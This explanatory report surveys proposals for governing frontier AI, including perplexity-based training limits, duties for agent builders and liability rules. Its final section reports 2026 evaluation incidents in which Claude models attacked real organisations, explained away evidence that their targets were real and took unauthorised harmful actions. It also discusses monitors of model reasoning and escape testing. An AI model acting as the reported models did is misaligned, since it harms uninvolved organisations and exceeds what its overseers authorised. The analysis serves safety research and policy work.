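In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that progress in predicting text explains much of the advance in AI. He expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity, which is the same as loss, reaches 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a specific safety milestone. One such milestone would be a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which he expects to become less reliable.

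On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). They therefore want limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could relax as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

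Perplexity has an important advantage over a FLOP count. If better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model with the same compute, the loss is lower. A developer can also measure loss throughout pre-training and stop when it reaches the limit. But there may be little time to prepare. At the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026, a model series would cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate.

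OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss figures are not directly comparable because the companies divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.70 and 0.54. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve this problem, but OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so other developers cannot repeat the test.

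Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to relying on it as a limit, because it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning and so leaves out much of what makes a model capable. He adds that loss is easy to manipulate, and that a limit would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

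OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals, which is similar to the problem compute thresholds have with small reasoning models.

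Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer could manipulate a perplexity limit. A model that assigned zero probability to the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a deception or a genuine improvement. They would need to inspect the developer's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to uncover any hidden abilities.

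Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers waiting at the limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. If the agreement collapsed or someone stole the methods, progress could be very fast. Existing pre-trained models may also be good enough already for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, in which case the limit would not cover the step that matters most.

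Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because even a temporary delay would give people more time to prepare and developers could improve the standard later. They would prefer a version that also limited research on pre-training algorithms. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging whether developers comply, and Pachocki does not name one. The embedded evaluators already have some of the access this job would require, but under their current agreements a developer could redact measurements showing it had crossed the limit.

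## Rules for those who build and run agents

A limit on perplexity or training compute applies to a model before builders and users give it tools, private data or a long time to work. These additions can make it more dangerous than it was when the developer tested it. The laws described in the previous section place duties on the company that trained the model, so some researchers want further rules for the companies that build and run agents.

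### Abilities that a model gains after training

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), nine researchers at Google DeepMind and two at GovAI, set out the case for such rules in June 2026. Their paper, *Position*, describes current practice as "model-level governance", in which a developer tests what a model can do, usually before release, and chooses safeguards to match. This works only if the tests reveal what other people will be able to do with the model. The paper uses "non-model gains" to mean improvements in ability that do not come from a better base model.

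Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and extra training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Asset gain comes from something the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data or military equipment. Its size is hard to estimate, but Goemans and colleagues cite a case where a specialised data set was as helpful as increasing training compute a thousandfold.

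Tests before release can miss all three. A developer has weeks and a limited budget to find the best way to use a model, while outsiders have as long as they like. The choice of scaffold alone can change a score by dozens of points, and testers cannot try data that is kept secret from them. The gains also combine. For example, a hacking agent can use special tools to recognise flaws and extra inference to search thousands of programs for them. Attackers can do this work too. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a spying campaign.

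Goemans and colleagues expect the problem to grow. If models start to learn continuously, the model in use will no longer be the one the developer tested. Millions of agents could share a subtle flaw or set off one another's mistakes, and nobody would see this by testing one agent alone.

Developers can improve their tests somewhat by estimating what someone with a given budget could get a model to do in a given time, rather than looking for the most it could ever do. They can also watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites after release and retest the model when someone finds a better technique.

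### Four places to add rules

Goemans and colleagues propose four additions to model-level governance.

| Approach | Who has the duty | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Builders of unusually capable agents | Test the whole agent and add safeguards | Finding these builders among thousands |
| Entity | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Review any release that lets a model reason for longer | Misses open-weight models and can become box-ticking |
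| Agent | Companies that deploy agents | Give each agent an identity and limit what it can access | Little is known about how agents interact |
| Cloud | Companies that rent out computing power | Check customers and investigate suspicious use | Privacy, cost and coordination between providers |

The system rules would not affect most builders. A language-learning app adds no dangerous capability to its underlying model, but a hacking agent might, and its builder is best placed to test it. Cloud monitoring would combine several weak signals. For example, if a customer's use of computing suddenly rose and a classifier also detected dangerous content, the provider might have grounds to read particular logs, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate reason for the work.

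Goemans and colleagues also recommend preparing society for the harms that get through. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which protects people no matter which model a would-be attacker uses.

Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. One is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, so the model remains the best place to act. Big Sleep and other impressive agents did rely on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains let more people reach a given level of danger, even if the most capable agents still need the best models. This is a good reason to worry, but it makes a weaker case for regulating builders, because many of the additional people would be running open-weight models with free scaffolds, which system and cloud rules affect least.

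The other objection is that the proposals are premature or impractical. Goemans and colleagues accept that some may not be ready yet, but argue that waiting for model-level governance to fail would leave governments unprepared. That argument supports research and trials more than new laws, and they mainly ask for research. Most of them also work for Google, which would share its present responsibilities with others under these proposals but take on new duties as a cloud provider.

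### Too many builders to supervise

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains why governments have hesitated to regulate builders directly. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by retraining it or by building a scaffold around it. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models in early 2025, many of them modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. These builders range from individuals to multinational companies, and some are criminals.

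A builder may not know that it has made a model more dangerous. Researchers have found that retraining a model on harmless, widely used data can weaken its safeguards. A small company that uses a model through an API can't inspect the weights and may know little about how the developer trained them. Few people have the expertise to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a law required thousands of safety cases, many would probably be bad.

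Rare faults are especially hard for a small company to find. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, the company needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $2 a run, those runs would cost $60,000. Testing a job that takes the agent a whole day would cost far more, and the company would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the scaffold changed.

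Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, though they note that proving the modification was responsible is difficult.

Governments can avoid most of these problems by placing the duties on the developer of the original model. They could require the developer to test likely modifications, including scaffolds, and to tell builders which changes are dangerous. They could also require it to vet customers before letting them retrain the model, watch for attempts to remove safeguards, and cut off anyone who tries. Several large developers already do some of this, and a regulator would have only a few companies to inspect.

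But a developer can do little of this once it has published a model's weights. If the law made developers responsible for everything their customers built, developers might forbid useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. The regulator would also have no direct power over a builder who deliberately made a model dangerous.

A government could instead rely on voluntary guidance and on tort law, under which people can sue those whose carelessness injures them. Tort law can cover harms that no legislator foresaw, but it applies only after the damage is done. Victims may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system they have never seen.

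Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance now and including modifications in any duties governments place on developers. If harm from modified models continues, they would add narrow duties for builders. These would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the builder either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe the modified model posed an unacceptable risk. The builder would have to register and show that it had not increased the risk too much or had brought it under control.

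Regulators could treat a modification as a warning sign if it used at least a tenth of the compute at which the law covers the original model. Under the EU's threshold, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1.6 million at the prices used earlier. This test would identify only expensive retraining. Writing a scaffold takes no training compute, so regulators would also have to look for other signs, such as a large improvement on high-risk tasks.

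### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

When several parties contribute to an accident, many lawyers and economists follow the principle that the law should place the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued for this principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose a software company builds a coding agent on a developer's model and sells it to 200 businesses, including the insurer. Each year the agent deletes a database at one customer in a hundred, which costs that customer $1 million. Together, the customers lose $2 million a year. In this invented example, each party could take one precaution:

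| Who acts | Precaution | Cost per year | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 customers | Let the agent work only on a copy of the data | $2 million | $2 million |
| The builder | Require a person to approve every deletion | $100,000 | $1.8 million |
| The model's developer | Retrain the model to be more careful | $5 million | $1 million |

If only one builder uses the model, that builder should clearly act first. But if a hundred similar builders use it, retraining would prevent $100 million of losses for the same $5 million, which is about the same value for money as the approval step. Even if every builder had already added the approval step, $20 million of losses would remain, and retraining would halve them. The principle can therefore justify duties for both the builder and the developer.

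A court would also look at how the particular accident happened. If the insurer gave the agent live records despite the builder's warning, the insurer could very easily have prevented the loss. If the scaffold allowed deletions without approval, the builder could have prevented it. If the model found a way around the approval step, the fault is partly in its training, and only the developer can change the training of a closed model.

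The principle works less well if the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply does not know about the danger or could not pay for the damage. A start-up with $50,000 in the bank has little to lose from a $1 million claim. The law could require the start-up to carry insurance, or require the developer to check that its customers are insured.

In the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, suggested starting with the user. The essay applies agency law, the rules on when an employer answers for what an employee does. Courts have already treated trading bots and web scrapers as tools of the people who use them. Ball would likewise make users answer for their agents, even for crimes committed on the users' behalf, unless an agent went wildly beyond its "employment". The user's instructions,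 the user agreement and perhaps the developer's instructions to the model would define the limits of that employment.

Ball thinks nobody could design a complete set of rules for agents in advance, and would let judges settle disputes over a user's liability case by case, as they have for human employees for centuries. If someone asks an agent to book a flight and it buys an expensive ticket, for example, the user would probably have to pay. If it kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive to get a free ticket, the user would have a good defence. Most disputes would fall between these two cases.

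This gives users a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully. But in the database example, the user's precaution costs twenty times as much as the builder's, so the user is the wrong party to bear the final loss. If their contract allows it, the insurer could try to recover the money from the builder. An outsider harmed by the agent would have no contract with anyone. Ball calls the essay speculative, and it doesn't settle who would pay when an agent does exceed its employment.

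### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A duty on one party can also change how much effort the others make. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of two companies. A generalist creates an AI system and raises its safety to level g. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular market and raises its safety to a final level S. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue in proportions they agree beforehand:

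generalist's profit = δ × r × S − c₀ × g²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) × r × S − c₁ × (S − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of it, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of safety work for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and a company that would lose money can leave the market.

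The results are easy to calculate if r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally:

| Minimum set by the regulator | Generalist's g | Final safety S | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the generalist, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

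Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.50. When the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will meet the minimum alone to stay in the market. The specialist has no reason to exceed the minimum, so the final product's safety falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter.

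Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. To backfire, the rule must set a minimum below the level of safety the companies would have reached without it. A minimum above that level cannot make the product less safe, but it may still let the generalist pass nearly all the cost to the specialist, as in the third row.

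Suitable legal minimums for safety work can make the product safer and raise both companies' profits. Each company would gain if the other did more safety work, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. A legal minimum binds them both. In the last row, safety doubles and each company earns a third more.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that both companies know each other's costs, the regulator can measure safety perfectly, and one company's safety work can replace the other's. In practice, a builder often can't make up for a model that ignores instructions. The results also assume that customers will pay for safety, which is unlikely when the victims are strangers. If the market gives companies almost no reason to make a product safe, even a low safety minimum may require more than they would have done otherwise, in which case the backfiring effect disappears.

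A minimum safety rule is more likely to lower safety when it applies to many different builders. In an example with three specialists, a single rule made the least safe product safer but the other two less safe. If a government gave builders a basic safety checklist that careful ones already exceeded, it could avoid this by also keeping or strengthening the developer's own duties.

### The test incidents of 2026

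According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found the three break-ins by Claude models mentioned in the previous section. In August it found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for leading developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The affected organisations did not notice the intrusions on their own.

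The mistakes in the test environment were simple. Neither company had properly checked the connection, and the models' instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that a fictional company in one exercise had the same name as a real website. Incidents were difficult to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

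Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, after a closer study, it put more of the blame on its models, which had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

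Irregular says the incident with the shared name reveals nothing notable about any particular model, partly because several developers' models attacked the same poorly protected site. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also treats the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, since three developers had used the same supplier. But Anthropic later tested several models in the same simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Because the environment was the same, the difference came from the models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the test may not predict what they would do in a real system.

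Under Calabresi's principle, Irregular and Anthropic should have prevented these incidents by checking the connection before each exercise. The check would have cost very little, and Anthropic believes it would have been enough. Retraining is expensive, and the newer models still misbehaved. The incidents therefore support imposing duties on those who run agents. But they are weak evidence that a government could supervise thousands of ordinary builders, because Irregular is a specialist firm that works closely with developers.

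Sealing off the environment doesn't work when an agent needs the internet to do its job. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it access. Most commercial agents also need some connection to the outside world, so their safety depends more on how the model behaves and how it is monitored. The classifiers that Anthropic attaches to Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but the testers were using models without classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Builders who use Fable 5 get this protection automatically, but those who run an open-weight model have to provide their own.

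Anthropic has since used its control over access to set rules for testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- keep the agent off the internet by default and verify this before every test;
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins;
- confirm that the task is possible, since an agent with an impossible task may look for a way around it;
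- tell the agent explicitly which systems and actions are off limits;
- monitor the agent continuously and stop it if it breaks those limits.

This is close to Williams and colleagues' proposal to work through the original developer. Anthropic knows its models' weaknesses, has few testers and can refuse access to any that do not comply. By its own account, it had also been relying too heavily on the test environment, much as the generalist in Laufer and colleagues' model relies on the specialist. Its new rules are useful only if it also keeps improving its models and its own checks.

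Contracts between developers and testers do not protect the organisations that an agent might attack. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the companies responsible for the July disclosures held the main evidence and examined it only after something else prompted them to. It advises businesses to ask their AI suppliers for a contractual right to be told about any incident that reaches the business's systems, even if it began at another company. But a business that buys nothing from the developer or the tester has no contract with them that could include this right. A law could require anyone who runs a powerful agent to keep records, review them promptly and warn the people the agent has harmed.
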